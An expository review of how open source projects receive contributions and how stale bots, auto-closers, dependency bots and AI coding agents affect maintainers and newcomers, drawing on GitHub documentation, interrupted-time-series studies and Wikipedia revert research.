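# Stale bots, maintainer automation and how communities accept AI agents

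## How open source projects receive contributions, and what bots do there

Open source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers write and maintain much of it, and many projects work publicly on GitHub, a website that stores a project's files, their history and the discussion about them. People in these projects have worked alongside bots for about a decade. In *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*, Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues (2022) define a bot as something that acts autonomously to some extent, has a user account and plays a role in the development team. Older, rule-based bots act on fixed conditions, such as a date or an empty form field, without a language model. AI coding agents, which arrived more recently, are built on large language models and write changes that they can submit with little human involvement. Researchers know a fair amount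 about how people responded to the older bots, but they don't yet know how much of this applies to the agents.

### From submission to merging or closing

Someone who finds a bug in a program can describe it in an issue, a public report of a bug or a request, with its own discussion thread. They can also offer a fix in a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that others review before it is added. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. The contributor edits a separate copy of the files (a fork, for someone without permission to change the project directly), then opens a pull request to have the changes added to the project. The pull request shows the description, the comments, the changed lines and the results of automated checks such as tests.

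A reviewer can then comment on the pull request, approve it, or request changes that the contributor should make before it is merged, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. The contributor revises and replies, sometimes over several rounds. Finally, a maintainer, a person with the right to accept or reject changes, either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it without merging.

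Maintainers may reject working code that doesn't fit the project's conventions, design or architecture, and their decision also depends partly on the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the community, according to the older research reviewed in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Newcomers, meaning contributors with few or no earlier contributions to the project, have little of either.

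An outsider also has few ways to move a contribution forward. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the lowest level of access is enough to open an issue, send a pull request from a fork and comment. Adding or removing labels, closing other people's pull requests and formally requesting a review require at least the "triage" role, one level up, and merging requires at least the "write" role above that. A contributor who has waited a month for a reviewer can do little more than comment or push another change.

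### Why maintainers' time is scarce

Every pull request needs somebody who knows the project well enough to judge it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) treats the time and expertise available for review as a finite shared resource, which in open source often comes from volunteers. The work continues after the merge, and GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that a contributor may get the credit for code that the maintainer then has to look after.

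Open source projects had review backlogs before generative AI. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in June 2016 the DefinitelyTyped project declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request from before May of that year. AI has increased the supply of contributions relative to the capacity to review them. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, while a human review still takes about as long as it did before. (The count covers only merged pull requests across the whole site, so it doesn't measure the queue at any one volunteer project.) Some incoming contributions are AI slop, maintainers' term for low-value contributions that they believe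 AI generated. Slop can look correct on the surface, so reviewers short of time may miss its defects.

### How a stale bot works

A stale bot is a rule-based bot that labels issues or pull requests inactive after a set time, then usually closes them. The original, Probot's *Stale*, came out in 2017. Its developers have since retired it in favour of a successor, GitHub's *Close Stale Issues and PRs*. With default settings the procedure is short:

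1. Look up when each open issue or pull request last changed.
2. If that was more than 60 days ago, and no exemption applies, attach a label and post a warning comment.
3. If nothing happens for another 7 days, close it.
4. If anyone comments or makes an update before then, remove the label and restart the 60 days.

A stale bot relies mainly on the date of the last update, and almost any activity counts as an update, including a comment, a changed label or a new commit. It doesn't matter who acted last or whose turn it is to act.

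In a hypothetical case, a contributor opens a pull request on 1 March and a maintainer asks for an additional test. On 10 March the contributor adds it and replies that everything is done, but the reviewer is busy. After sixty days without activity, on 9 May, the stale bot adds its label and comments, in Probot's default wording, that the item "has not had recent activity" and will be closed if none follows. On 16 May the bot closes the pull request, removing the contributor's work from the queue even though the delay was entirely on the project's side.

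If the contributor answers on 12 May, even with "still waiting", the bot removes the label and restarts its count of inactive days. If there is no further activity, it adds the label again on 11 July and closes the pull request on 18 July. About six such comments a year would keep the pull request open indefinitely without a review. Once the bot has closed it, the contributor has to persuade a maintainer to reopen it or submit the change again, because the general permission to reopen pull requests also begins at the triage role.

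Maintainers can prevent this by exempting certain labels, milestones or assignees. *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, by Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, examined the settings files of 765 projects that had adopted the original bot. Of the 101 projects with separate settings for pull requests, 59 exempted those labelled "needs review", which would have protected the contributor above if someone with triage rights had added the label. Only 20 of the 589 projects that used the same settings for issues and pull requests exempted that label. The figure of 59 may overstate how many projects chose the exemption independently, because two unrelated exemptions also appear in exactly 59 projects, which suggests that a group of related projects copied one file. Many contributors also get less time than in the example, since the median time before the bot applied its label was 14 days in the separate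 pull request settings. The original default label, used by 245 of the 589 projects, was "wontfix", which implies that the change had been rejected when perhaps nobody had looked at it.

Probot's developers anticipated the complaint. They acknowledge that a robot closing people's work may seem inhospitable, but argue that a successful project always has more work than people to do it, and that leaving a contribution open while ignoring it sets false expectations. They add that a comment is enough to keep the conversation alive, which is true, but a comment doesn't help find a reviewer.

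### Dependency bots, auto-closers and AI coding agents

Dependency bots, of which Dependabot is the main example, open pull requests to update the outside software a project relies on. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*, a maintainer turns Dependabot on by adding a configuration file. The bot then checks for newer releases of the software in use and proposes updates. People check the tests, read the release notes and merge. Dependabot pauses if maintainers stop interacting with its pull requests, the reverse of what happened to the contributor in May. Dependency bots dominate the older research on bots that contribute code. In *Dependency management bots in open-source systems*, Erlenhov et al. (2022) checked 54 tools from a dataset of supposed bots and found that only ten met a stricter definition of a bot, nine of them dependency bots.

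An auto-closer is any automation that closes contributions for failing a rule. Django, a framework for building websites, has one. According to the forum thread *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators*, a pull request needs a link to a ticket that the project has accepted (except for trivial changes), a real description, a completed checklist and a filled-in box on the use of AI. If something is missing, the workflow comments on what to fix and closes the pull request. *vouch*, a tool by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, checks who the contributor is. A project can have it close pull requests from anyone whom no trusted person has vouched for, while bots and collaborators with write access pass automatically. A stale bot can also work as an auto-closer. In *Fix*, the contributor bartvdbraak (2024) set up a stale workflow for the 3D graphics program Blender with both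 timers at zero, so that it closes every new pull request on GitHub immediately.

AI coding agents do more of a contributor's job than rule-based bots, which respond to narrow triggers with templated messages. In an example from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a person assigns an issue to GitHub's agent, Copilot, which writes the change and submits it with a description. When a human reviewer objects, the agent revises the code and replies. Li and colleagues collected 932,791 pull requests by five such agents, from 116,211 repositories (a repository is a project's store of files), up to 1 August 2025. Copilot usually waits for an assignment, whereas Devin, from another company, can explore the code and select tasks, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). According to the same paper, the dataset identifies agents' work by bot accounts, labels that the agent platforms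 add, and traces in the record of changes. It therefore misses an agent's code if a contributor submits it from a personal account and leaves none of these signs. For this reason, disclosure (telling the community that an account is automated or that a contribution was made with AI) is important.

### Two distinctions

Gatekeeping bots act for maintainers on other people's contributions, while contributing bots submit their own. Automation can also be classified as invited, if the receiving project chose to install or request it, or uninvited, if it arrives without the project's consent.

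| Automation | What it does | Did the receiving project choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale bot | Gatekeeping | Yes |
| Auto-closer | Gatekeeping | Yes |
| Dependency bot switched on by a maintainer | Contributing | Yes |
| AI coding agent assigned by a maintainer | Contributing | Yes |
| AI coding agent run by an outsider | Contributing | No |

The table has no uninvited gatekeeper because closing someone else's pull request on GitHub requires a role that the project must grant, whereas submitting one requires only a fork. An uninvited bot could still post reviews, since anyone with read access may do that. The same AI product can be invited or uninvited. Repository owners can opt out of Copilot's agent, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, but they have no such setting to block code that a stranger generated elsewhere and submitted by hand.

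The technology does not settle the first distinction either. Devin's *Stale PR Cleanup* is a template for a weekly run in which an AI agent finds idle pull requests and reminds the author, updates the branch or closes the request. The agent does a stale bot's job, but uses some judgement about context instead of a fixed rule.

"Invited" also describes only the project's choice. The contributor in the worked example never agreed to the stale bot and may well have learned of it from its warning.

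### What "acceptance" can mean

Community acceptance of automation can mean four things. The first and narrowest is that maintainers merge what the automation submits. Researchers measure this as a merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted into the project, which is hard to interpret unless they state whether they counted all pull requests or, for example, only those already merged or closed. The second is that maintainers keep the bot installed. The third is that people keep contributing. The opposite, abandonment, is ambiguous because a contributor may leave one pull request unfinished or leave the project. The fourth is that members regard the automation as legitimate, meaning that they think it belongs in the project even when a decision goes against them.

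A bot can succeed by one of these meanings without succeeding by the others, as the stale bot shows. Khatoonabadi and colleagues studied 20 large projects that had used it for at least a year, so by the second meaning it was a success. But the number of active contributors fell after adoption, and parts of the wider open source community disputed the bot's legitimacy, calling it "harmful" and a "false economy". Merging doesn't apply, because a stale bot submits nothing to merge. A maintainer who checked only whether the bot was still running would have missed both the loss of contributors and the dispute.

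Each research method shows only part of how bots affect projects. Before-and-after studies can show that contributor numbers or review times changed when a project adopted a bot, but the bot may not be the cause, because projects tend to install bots when something is already going wrong, and another change in the same months could have the same effect. Repository records show what people merged, closed or uninstalled in a very large number of cases, but they contain few of the reasons, and no trace of people who read a bot's message and left without replying. Interviews and surveys supply reasons. Wessel and colleagues based their bot guidelines on a survey of 205 contributors and 23 maintainers and on interviews with 21 practitioners, which is enough to learn what annoys people, such as unsolicited actions, but not how common that annoyance is across GitHub.

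Field experiments come closest to isolating a cause. If a researcher submits comparable changes under a bot's name and under a human's, any difference in treatment can be attributed to the label, at least for the kind of change and project tested. Written rules on AI contributions show what a community has declared legitimate, but not whether anyone enforces them. Reports of single incidents show that something can happen, and often how it unfolded in detail. They don't show how often it happens, and people seldom write up ordinary incidents.

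## Before-and-after studies of projects that adopted stale bots

Khatoonabadi and colleagues compared 20 large projects before and after they adopted the original stale bot. After adoption, pull requests that maintainers eventually merged got their first review sooner, but projects merged fewer pull requests and had fewer active contributors than their earlier growth would have predicted. It is much harder to tell how much the bot contributed to these changes.

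The 20 projects include the package manager Homebrew, the home automation system Home Assistant and the data visualisation tool Grafana. The median project had about 19,000 pull requests, 1,137 contributors and 41 maintainers. Khatoonabadi and colleagues treated the bot's first action on a pull request as the date of adoption and studied the 12 months before and after it. They chose the projects with the most pull requests among those that had used the bot for at least 12 consecutive months, so the sample could not include a project whose maintainers disliked the results and removed the bot after six months.

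### How the study estimates an effect

The method, interrupted time series, starts from the trend in the monthly figures before adoption and extends it over the following year. The extension serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the bot, and the estimated effect is the gap between the counterfactual and the trend that the project actually followed. Khatoonabadi and colleagues applied this to 13 indicators. They cover the number of pull requests merged and closed each month, the waits for reviews, the time to a final decision, the number of comments, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) and the number of active contributors. The equation is the same for each:

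$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time}_t + \beta_2\,\text{adoption}_t + \beta_3\,\text{time since adoption}_t + \beta_4\,\text{controls}$$

- $Y_t$ is the value of the indicator in month $t$, for example the number of active contributors.
- $\beta_0$ is the starting level, which the model allows to differ from project to project.
- *Time* counts the months from 1 to 24, so $\beta_1$ is the trend that existed before adoption.
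- *Adoption* is 0 before the bot arrives and 1 afterwards, so $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump or drop.
- *Time since adoption* stays at 0 until the bot arrives and then counts from 1 to 12, so $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend. The new trend is $\beta_1 + \beta_3$.
- The *controls* are the project's age and its numbers of pull requests, contributors and maintainers, all as they stood at adoption.

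The models use logarithms of the indicators, so a small coefficient is roughly a percentage change. For active contributors, $\beta_1$ is 0.026, $\beta_2$ is 0.003 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and $\beta_3$ is −0.022. The number of contributors had therefore been growing by about 2.6% a month, did not jump or drop when projects adopted the bot, and grew by about 0.4% a month afterward.

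As an illustration, take an invented project with 100 active contributors in the last month before adoption, and apply those two growth rates.

| Month after adoption | Projected without the bot | With the bot | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.6 | 100.4 | 2% |
| 6 | 116.9 | 102.4 | 12% |
| 12 | 136.6 | 104.9 | 23% |
| Average over the year | 118.9 | 102.6 | 14% |

The average matches the published result of 14% fewer active contributors a month, but the invented project still ends the year with more contributors than it started with. The "considerable decrease" in contributors that Khatoonabadi and colleagues report is a shortfall against a projection, so it does not show that the projects shrank. In this example, the projection was for 37% growth in a year.

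### What changed after adoption

Six of the 13 indicators changed significantly. The table gives those six and two that might have been expected to change but did not.

| Indicator | Difference from the projection |
|---|---|
| Pull requests closed without merging | 15% more in the first month, 10% fewer over the year |
| Pull requests merged | 24% fewer over the year |
| Wait for a first review, merged pull requests | 21% shorter over the year |
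| Wait for a first review, closed pull requests | No significant change |
| Time until closure, closed pull requests | 22% shorter in the twelfth month |
| Commits per merged pull request | 11% fewer over the year |
| Comments per pull request | No significant change |
| Active contributors | 14% fewer a month |

The bot clears out old pull requests as soon as it starts, and a maintainer would install it for this early rise in closures. Based on the published coefficients, closures stayed above the projected level for about four months, then fell below it. Merges were still rising at the end of the year, though more slowly than before.

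Oddly, merges and closures both fell short. Either fewer pull requests were coming in or more were staying open, and none of the 13 indicators counts how many were opened. The difference matters to a maintainer, because the first would mean that the project was attracting less work and the second that it was getting through less of the work it attracted.

Khatoonabadi and colleagues interpret the faster first reviews as a sign that maintainers were concentrating on pull requests likely to be merged and leaving the others until the bot closed them. That fits the finding that closed pull requests waited longer and longer for a first review, a trend that adoption did not significantly change. But the bot could also have shortened the average wait among merged pull requests without any reviewer working faster. Suppose that before adoption some pull requests waited three months for a reviewer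 and then got merged. With the bot running, some of those would be closed before a reviewer reached them, so they would no longer count toward that average.

The researchers had expected the bot's warnings to restart stalled conversations, so they were surprised that the number of human comments per pull request didn't go up. This suggests that the warnings didn't often bring reviewers back.

Four of the six significant results are only just below the conventional 5% threshold, and with 13 indicators tested, one or two could be due to chance. The slowdown in contributors has the strongest statistical support of the six (p < 0.001) and is unlikely to be due to chance.

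### Heavy use followed the settings, not the backlog

The 20 projects used the bot to very different extents. In the average month, it commented on, labelled or closed between 2.9% and 70.8% of a project's open pull requests. Khatoonabadi and colleagues found no significant relationship between the bot's activity and the size of the backlog (a correlation of −0.31). They did find a strong relationship between its activity and the number of days a pull request could sit idle before the bot labelled it (−0.79), with the bot acting on more pull requests when the limit was shorter.

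The share of pull requests the bot acted on differed widely between two projects. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, had 2,054 open pull requests when it adopted the bot. It set an inactivity limit of 180 days and did not let the bot close anything, and the bot acted on about 7% of open pull requests a month. The blockchain project Solana had 27 open pull requests and a limit of 15 days, and the bot acted on 71% a month and closed 31%.

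In the 2019 study of settings files from 765 projects, Wessel and colleagues found that 453 (59%) never edited the file after adding it, and 49 had kept the supplied example exactly. They conclude that the bot takes little effort to run, but the figures could also mean that many maintainers picked a time limit once and never checked how it affected contributors. At least a few had misunderstood the tool, since eight projects had set the limit at more than 36,000 days, or about a century.

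SaltStack, a server management project, took much more care. Its maintainers changed the file 59 times between May and December 2017, lowering the limit by 10 to 30 days at a time to avoid having to check too many newly stale items by hand at once. By December 2018, the bot had closed more than 3,500 issues there. Of the 765 projects, 77 switched off automatic closing, so the bot only labelled items and posted warnings.

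### Whose pull requests the bot touched

Khatoonabadi and colleagues also looked at the 126,378 pull requests that the 20 projects merged or closed during their first year with the bot. The bot had acted on 6,833 of them, or 5.4%. This count includes pull requests that the bot only labeled or warned about, so it closed fewer than that. The share is much lower than the monthly figures for open pull requests because projects merge or close most pull requests before they have been idle long enough for the bot to act.

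Those 6,833 pull requests came from less experienced contributors, who most need help from reviewers. In all 20 projects, these contributors had submitted fewer earlier pull requests than the people who opened the rest. In 19 projects they had a lower acceptance rate, and in 18 they had joined more recently.

The evidence is mixed on whether these pull requests were simply poor contributions that their contributors had abandoned. Their lower acceptance rates suggest that they were. However, in 14 of the projects, the pull requests that the bot touched had gained more commits after submission than the others, so their contributors had usually kept working on them. They had also waited longer for a first review in 13 projects, and the gaps between replies were longer in 19. In Homebrew's main repository, the median wait for a first review was 14 hours longer, and the median gap between replies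 was 146 hours longer. Some of this difference is expected, because the bot reacts only to pull requests that have gone quiet. The longer wait for a first review is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that the project had often kept the contributor waiting.

Homebrew also shows a weakness in the comparison. Contributors whose pull requests the bot touched had a median of 4,343 fewer earlier submissions than those whose pull requests it didn't touch. The typical untouched pull request must therefore have come from an account with more than four thousand earlier submissions. Such an account belongs to a central contributor or another bot, and almost anyone would look inexperienced by comparison.

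### Whether the bot caused the slowdown

Khatoonabadi and colleagues say they cannot conclusively claim that the bot caused the changes. The projects chose when to adopt it, and maintainers who install a bot because they have fallen behind also answer slowly. Contributors give slow answers as one of their reasons for leaving, whether or not a project has a bot. At least one project also made another change shortly before adopting the bot. DevExtreme, a toolkit for building web pages, had begun running its automated tests on incoming pull requests less than a month earlier.

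The researchers fitted one model to all 20 projects to pick up changes that most of them shared. They argue that most of the projects are unlikely to have made some other major change in the same month they adopted the bot. This is a reasonable answer to coincidences like the one at DevExtreme. It is a weaker answer to the worry about overstretched maintainers, because if that pressure leads most projects to install the bot, it will be present at nearly every adoption. The model also estimates a single average change in the trend, and a few projects with large slowdowns could account for much of it.

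Another problem is the assumption that growth would have continued at the old rate. University of Washington (2025) describes research on many online projects built by volunteers, from Wikipedia editions to sites about rock climbing and open source software. Contributions typically rose steeply, then began a gradual decline after five to seven years. Going by the ages that Khatoonabadi and colleagues list, the median project in their sample was about four and a half years old when it adopted the stale bot, so growth might have slowed anyway. Their control for age does not account for this, because it is a single number for each project, which can raise or lower the project's whole trend line but not make it curve.

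The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If growth in the hypothetical project above would have slowed from 2.6% to 1.5% a month anyway, for unrelated reasons, the same contributor counts would imply a shortfall of 7% instead of 14%.

The study did not follow similar projects without the bot over the same months, which would have shown how much growth slows by itself. By contrast, *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) reports a controlled experiment on Wikipedia in which some newcomers got a page of suggested tasks and others did not. According to the summary in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), the trial covered 244,060 people in 27 language editions and found a small rise in the share who made a first edit, but no effect on whether they stayed. If every newcomer had received the page, researchers could have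 mistaken any change in retention during those months for its effect. A project could test a stale bot in much the same way by letting it act on a random half of idle pull requests.

Finally, the study counted contributors each month without following the people whose work the bot had closed. The missing contributors may have been those people, onlookers who saw the closures and never submitted anything, or regulars who left for other reasons. A bot touching 5.4% of pull requests could conceivably produce a 14% shortfall in contributors, since newcomers make up a larger share of contributors than of contributions, but the data do not show that this happened. The count may also contain an artefact. The paper describes building its monthly indicators from the pull requests merged or closed in that month. If this includes the contributor count, someone whose pull request was still open would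 not have counted as active, and fewer merges and closures would by themselves have lowered the number of active contributors.

The bot may still have contributed to the slowdown, which came at about the time of adoption. It acted mainly on submissions from newcomers who had been waiting for an answer, where one would expect it to do harm. But the 14% figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of the effect of installing a stale bot.

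### The same method applied to other tools

Tools that never close anyone's work offer a comparison for the stale bot result. Khatoonabadi and colleagues summarise before-and-after findings for two of them. After projects adopted Travis CI, which runs a project's tests automatically, the number of merged pull requests grew more slowly, and the number of closed ones, which had been rising, began to fall. After projects adopted GitHub Actions, a general system for automating tasks, they merged and closed fewer pull requests. Both results are close to the pattern for the stale bot. Perhaps each tool discourages contributors in its own way, but a simpler explanation is that projects tend to adopt automation when their growth is already levelling off.

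Code review bots had different effects. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same equation to study 1,194 projects, with a year of data on either side of adoption, leaving out the 30 days around the adoption date. Almost all the projects used Codecov or Coveralls, which comment on each pull request with the share of the code that the project's tests cover. At adoption, the number of merged pull requests rose by roughly 10% and the number rejected fell by roughly 15%, and both trends then continued a little faster than before. Merging took longer at first, with no significant change in the trend afterwards, while rejections gradually became quicker. Human discussion on merged pull requests rose slightly and then declined.

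So adopting a bot does not always go with fewer merges. The type of bot may explain why the two studies had different results, because a contributor gets a coverage report within minutes and can act on it, whereas a stale warning shows only that nobody has replied. But the studies also used different controls. The study of code review bots controlled for the number of pull requests each project received every month, so it found that projects merged more for a given number of incoming pull requests. The stale bot study used controls fixed at the date of adoption, so its projects may have merged fewer pull requests because they received fewer. The study of code review bots did not test whether the number of active contributors changed after adoption, so it doesn't show whether anybody left.

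Before their main study of 1,194 projects, Wessel and colleagues compared the years before and after bot adoption in two projects, the programming language Julia and the web framework CakePHP. In CakePHP, comments and commits per pull request rose after adoption. Across the 1,194 projects, however, comments on merged pull requests fell over time and the trend in commits did not change. A maintainer who relies on the experience of one or two well-known projects could therefore expect the wrong effects, and a sample of 20 projects only partly reduces that risk.

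### Automated rejection on Wikipedia

The stale bot study lacks a record of what individual newcomers did after someone rejected their work, but Wikipedia has one. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) wanted to explain why the number of active editors on the English edition went into a long decline after peaking at 56,400 in March 2007. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the change appears immediately. Other editors usually reject a change by reverting it, which means restoring the earlier version.

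To check whether later newcomers were reverted more because their edits were worse, the researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. They separated newcomers who were at least trying to help from vandals and pranksters. The share of newcomers who were well-meaning fell before 2006 and then held fairly steady. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

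Halfaker and colleagues then tested whether the way an edit was reverted was related to whether newcomers stayed. Some reverts came from fully automatic bots, but more came from people using tools such as Huggle, which shows suspicious edits one after another and lets the user reject each with a click. Among 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, those reverted in their first session had about half the odds of staying, and the odds were about halved again when the revert was made with a tool. For the 1,708 newcomers rated as well-meaning, the estimated extra effect of a tool was even larger but extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval running from almost no difference to a reduction in the odds of nearly 99%. The evidence that automation makes rejection worse is therefore good for newcomers in general but thin for well-meaning ones, whom a community would most like to keep.

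The researchers suspected that the harm came from the impersonal way people used the tools. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose change is reverted raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who reverted it replies. When newcomers did so, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the ordinary website, replied 53% of the time on average, and users of Huggle 7%. The major bots could not reply, yet 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot had reverted them. Twinkle users replied nearly as often as people working by hand, so it seems editors could automate part of the work and still answer people. A contributor who replies to a stale bot's warning is in a similar position to those 918 newcomers, except that the reply resets the bot's inactivity timer.

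The rise in reverts cannot directly explain most of the fall in retention. Between 2006 and 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had a first-session edit reverted rose by about 12 percentage points. Even if all these extra newcomers had left because of the revert, and about a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, retention would have fallen by about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles and later rejections would add to the 3 points. Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely to stay each year, whether or not anyone had rejected their work, so something else was discouraging them too.

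Later researchers confirmed part of the account. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (2018), repeated much of the analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, many of them about games and popular culture. Newcomers whose first edits were reverted were again less likely to stay, by almost the same margin as on Wikipedia. The Community Data Science Collective's summary in *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) adds that the 769 wikis rose and declined at similar ages but in different calendar years, which makes it unlikely that Facebook or smartphones caused the declines. The claim about automation remained untested, because bots reverted so few newcomers on these wikis that the analysis could have missed an effect as large as the original one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also caution against drawing causal conclusions from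 any of their results.

Some evidence suggests that stricter gatekeeping does not necessarily drive people away. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) used interrupted time series to study 17 Wikipedia editions that had introduced FlaggedRevs, which hides edits by new and unregistered users from ordinary readers until a trusted editor approves them. The system kept most bad edits out of sight. People without accounts edited less after it was introduced, but the number of edits by first-time registered users showed no significant change. The share of newcomers who came back for a second session within 60 days fell by about 2%, from 67% in the group for which the paper gives a figure. Returning once is a weak measure of retention, and like the stale bot study, this one had no comparison group. Still, it found little harm from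 making newcomers wait. Under FlaggedRevs, a person is meant to review each hidden edit, whereas a stale bot can close a contribution that nobody has looked at.

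## Repository records of how people treat rule-based bots

The before-and-after studies counted what whole projects did each month. GitHub's public records also show whether anyone reacted or replied to an individual bot message or pull request, and whether the pull request was merged or closed. Researchers have collected millions of these records without intervening in the projects. Most bot comments got no visible reaction. Open dislike was rare, and much of it was directed at the stale bot, while many projects accepted most of what their dependency bots proposed.

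### Reactions to bot comments

GitHub users can react to a comment with one of eight emoji, including a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In *An Exploratory Study of Reactions to Bot Comments on GitHub*, Farah, Spaenlehauer and colleagues (2022) collected 54 million comments that people and bots had posted on issues in 2020. Thumbs-down made up 14.5% of the reactions to bots and 2.19% of the reactions to humans. Among the ten bots that drew reactions from the most people, the thumbs-down share was 65.0% for the original stale bot and averaged about 9% for the other nine.

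These percentages leave out the comments that nobody reacted to, which in the bots' case means nearly all of them. Of the 10.3 million bot comments still online when the researchers looked, 0.182% had drawn any reaction, compared with 8.92% of 38.7 million human comments. Some silence is normal on GitHub, since Borges, Brito and Valente, in *Beyond Textual Issues* (2019), found that 89% of comments had no reactions, but bots met with far more of it. Counting thumbs-down per comment instead of per reaction even reverses the comparison. Bots received about 4 for every 10,000 comments and humans about 31. People seldom bother to react to a bot, and when they do, they are more often complaining. (The paper does not give the number of comments the stale bot posted, so its 65% cannot be converted in the same way.)

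Farah and colleagues suggest that people may feel freer to criticise a program, and that some bots do unwelcome jobs. The second explanation has better support, because reactions differed so much between bots. Hearts made up 28.8% of the reactions to a bot that welcomes newcomers and 19.0% of those to a bot that credits people for their contributions. The wording of a bot's message also affects the reactions. One bot guesses whether an issue is a bug, a question or a request, and asks readers to rate its guess with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up made up 87.5% of its reactions. It drew at least 12% of all reactions to bots, so the average for bots would look a little worse without it.

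The researchers also read 100 bot comments that had drawn a laugh. Sixteen were about closing an issue, and in eight of those the bot had done something users would not have expected. For instance, one bot closed an issue that someone had recently reported as still present.

The data cover only issues, so the thumbs-down reactions came from people following bug reports and requests, who may never have submitted code. For pull requests, there is only a general baseline. *More Than React* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) found that negative emoji made up between 0.5% and 1.5% of reactions to pull request comments.

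### Why projects merge fewer of the bots' pull requests

In an earlier trial, Marvin Wyrich and co-authors ran a bot that tidied up code in a student team for 41 days. All the students they interviewed found it useful, but few felt responsible for its pull requests, some of which stayed open for a week or more. Unlike a student, the bot could not go and ask a teammate for a review.

In *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?*, Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021) examined whether bots were at a disadvantage more widely, using 20.6 million pull requests opened on GitHub between January 2019 and May 2020. They identified 4,654 bot accounts, which had opened a third of these pull requests. Projects had merged 37.38% of the bots' pull requests and 72.53% of the humans'. Both percentages are out of all pull requests in each group, including those still open.

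People also took longer to respond to bots. The average wait for a first human comment or closure was 12.3 hours for a bot and 13 minutes for a human. But waiting times varied so much within each group that the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Thirteen minutes is also implausibly fast for a response to a stranger's contribution to a volunteer project, so the human group probably includes many people who merged their own changes or worked closely with the reviewer. This makes it a poor measure of how projects treat outsiders.

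The figures for bots mostly describe dependency bots. Dependabot used two accounts in this period, one of them for a preview version, and Wyrich and colleagues list the pull requests from each. Their share of all bot pull requests was

$$\frac{3{,}022{,}938 + 1{,}222{,}893}{6{,}853{,}040} \approx 62\%$$

Six other dependency bots among the twelve most active accounts bring the total to 76%. The human pull requests were much more varied, so the study largely compares routine version updates with every other kind of work. The researchers acknowledge this and add that maintainers may see updates as less urgent.

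Dependency bots also accumulate unmerged pull requests by keeping up with new releases. Suppose a library publishes five versions in a month, and the project's maintainer merges updates once a month. The bot opens a pull request for each version and closes the first four as they become obsolete, and the maintainer merges the fifth. The project is up to date, but the bot's merge rate is 20%. A person doing the same job might have kept revising a single pull request and ended with a rate of 100%.

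In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021), Alfadel and colleagues studied pull requests that replace dependency versions with known vulnerabilities. Projects merged about 65% of these, and Dependabot itself closed 94% of the rest, often because a newer version had come out, according to a summary in *There's No Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023). Only about 2% of the total were closed directly by a person or left open. Dependabot closes an obsolete pull request in the same way whether the maintainer was about to merge it or had ignored it for weeks, so the low number of outright rejections doesn't mean that maintainers welcomed the updates Dependabot closed.

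The gap is narrower when the bots and the people work in the same group of projects. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) examined the repositories of Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, where projects merged 88.74% of 44,785 human pull requests, 68.61% of 790 from Dependabot and 63.72% of 4,195 from other bots. The median time to merge was about seven or eight hours for all three.

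Erlenhov et al. found no gap between the merge rates of humans and bots in 93 projects, where maintainers merged roughly half of the pull requests from each. However, their human sample was unusual because it included only pull requests in which a bot was involved or mentioned. The rates for individual bots ranged from 17% for Depfu to 76% for Renovate, although both do much the same job. A single merge rate for all bots is therefore a poor guide to how maintainers will treat a particular one, and the same caution applies to merge rates for AI coding agents.

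### Greenkeeper: more updates and many alerts

Dependency bots are the main rule-based example of invited contributing bots. Greenkeeper, an early one for JavaScript projects, closed in 2020.

In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) compared 2,578 projects that used Greenkeeper, which opens pull requests automatically, with 1,273 that used no such tool. A third group of 3,619 projects displayed a badge, a small image on the project's page that turns red when outside software the project uses is out of date. Greenkeeper projects updated 1.6 times as often as those without a tool, and badge projects 1.4 times as often. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have been available without automated pull requests. However, the projects chose their own tools, and developers who install one probably already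 care more about updates.

Projects merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Automated tests failed on 24% of the pull requests for which the researchers found test results, so projects had some reason for caution. Projects using Greenkeeper also went back to an older version of a dependency 35% more often than projects without a tool, typically two or three days after updating.

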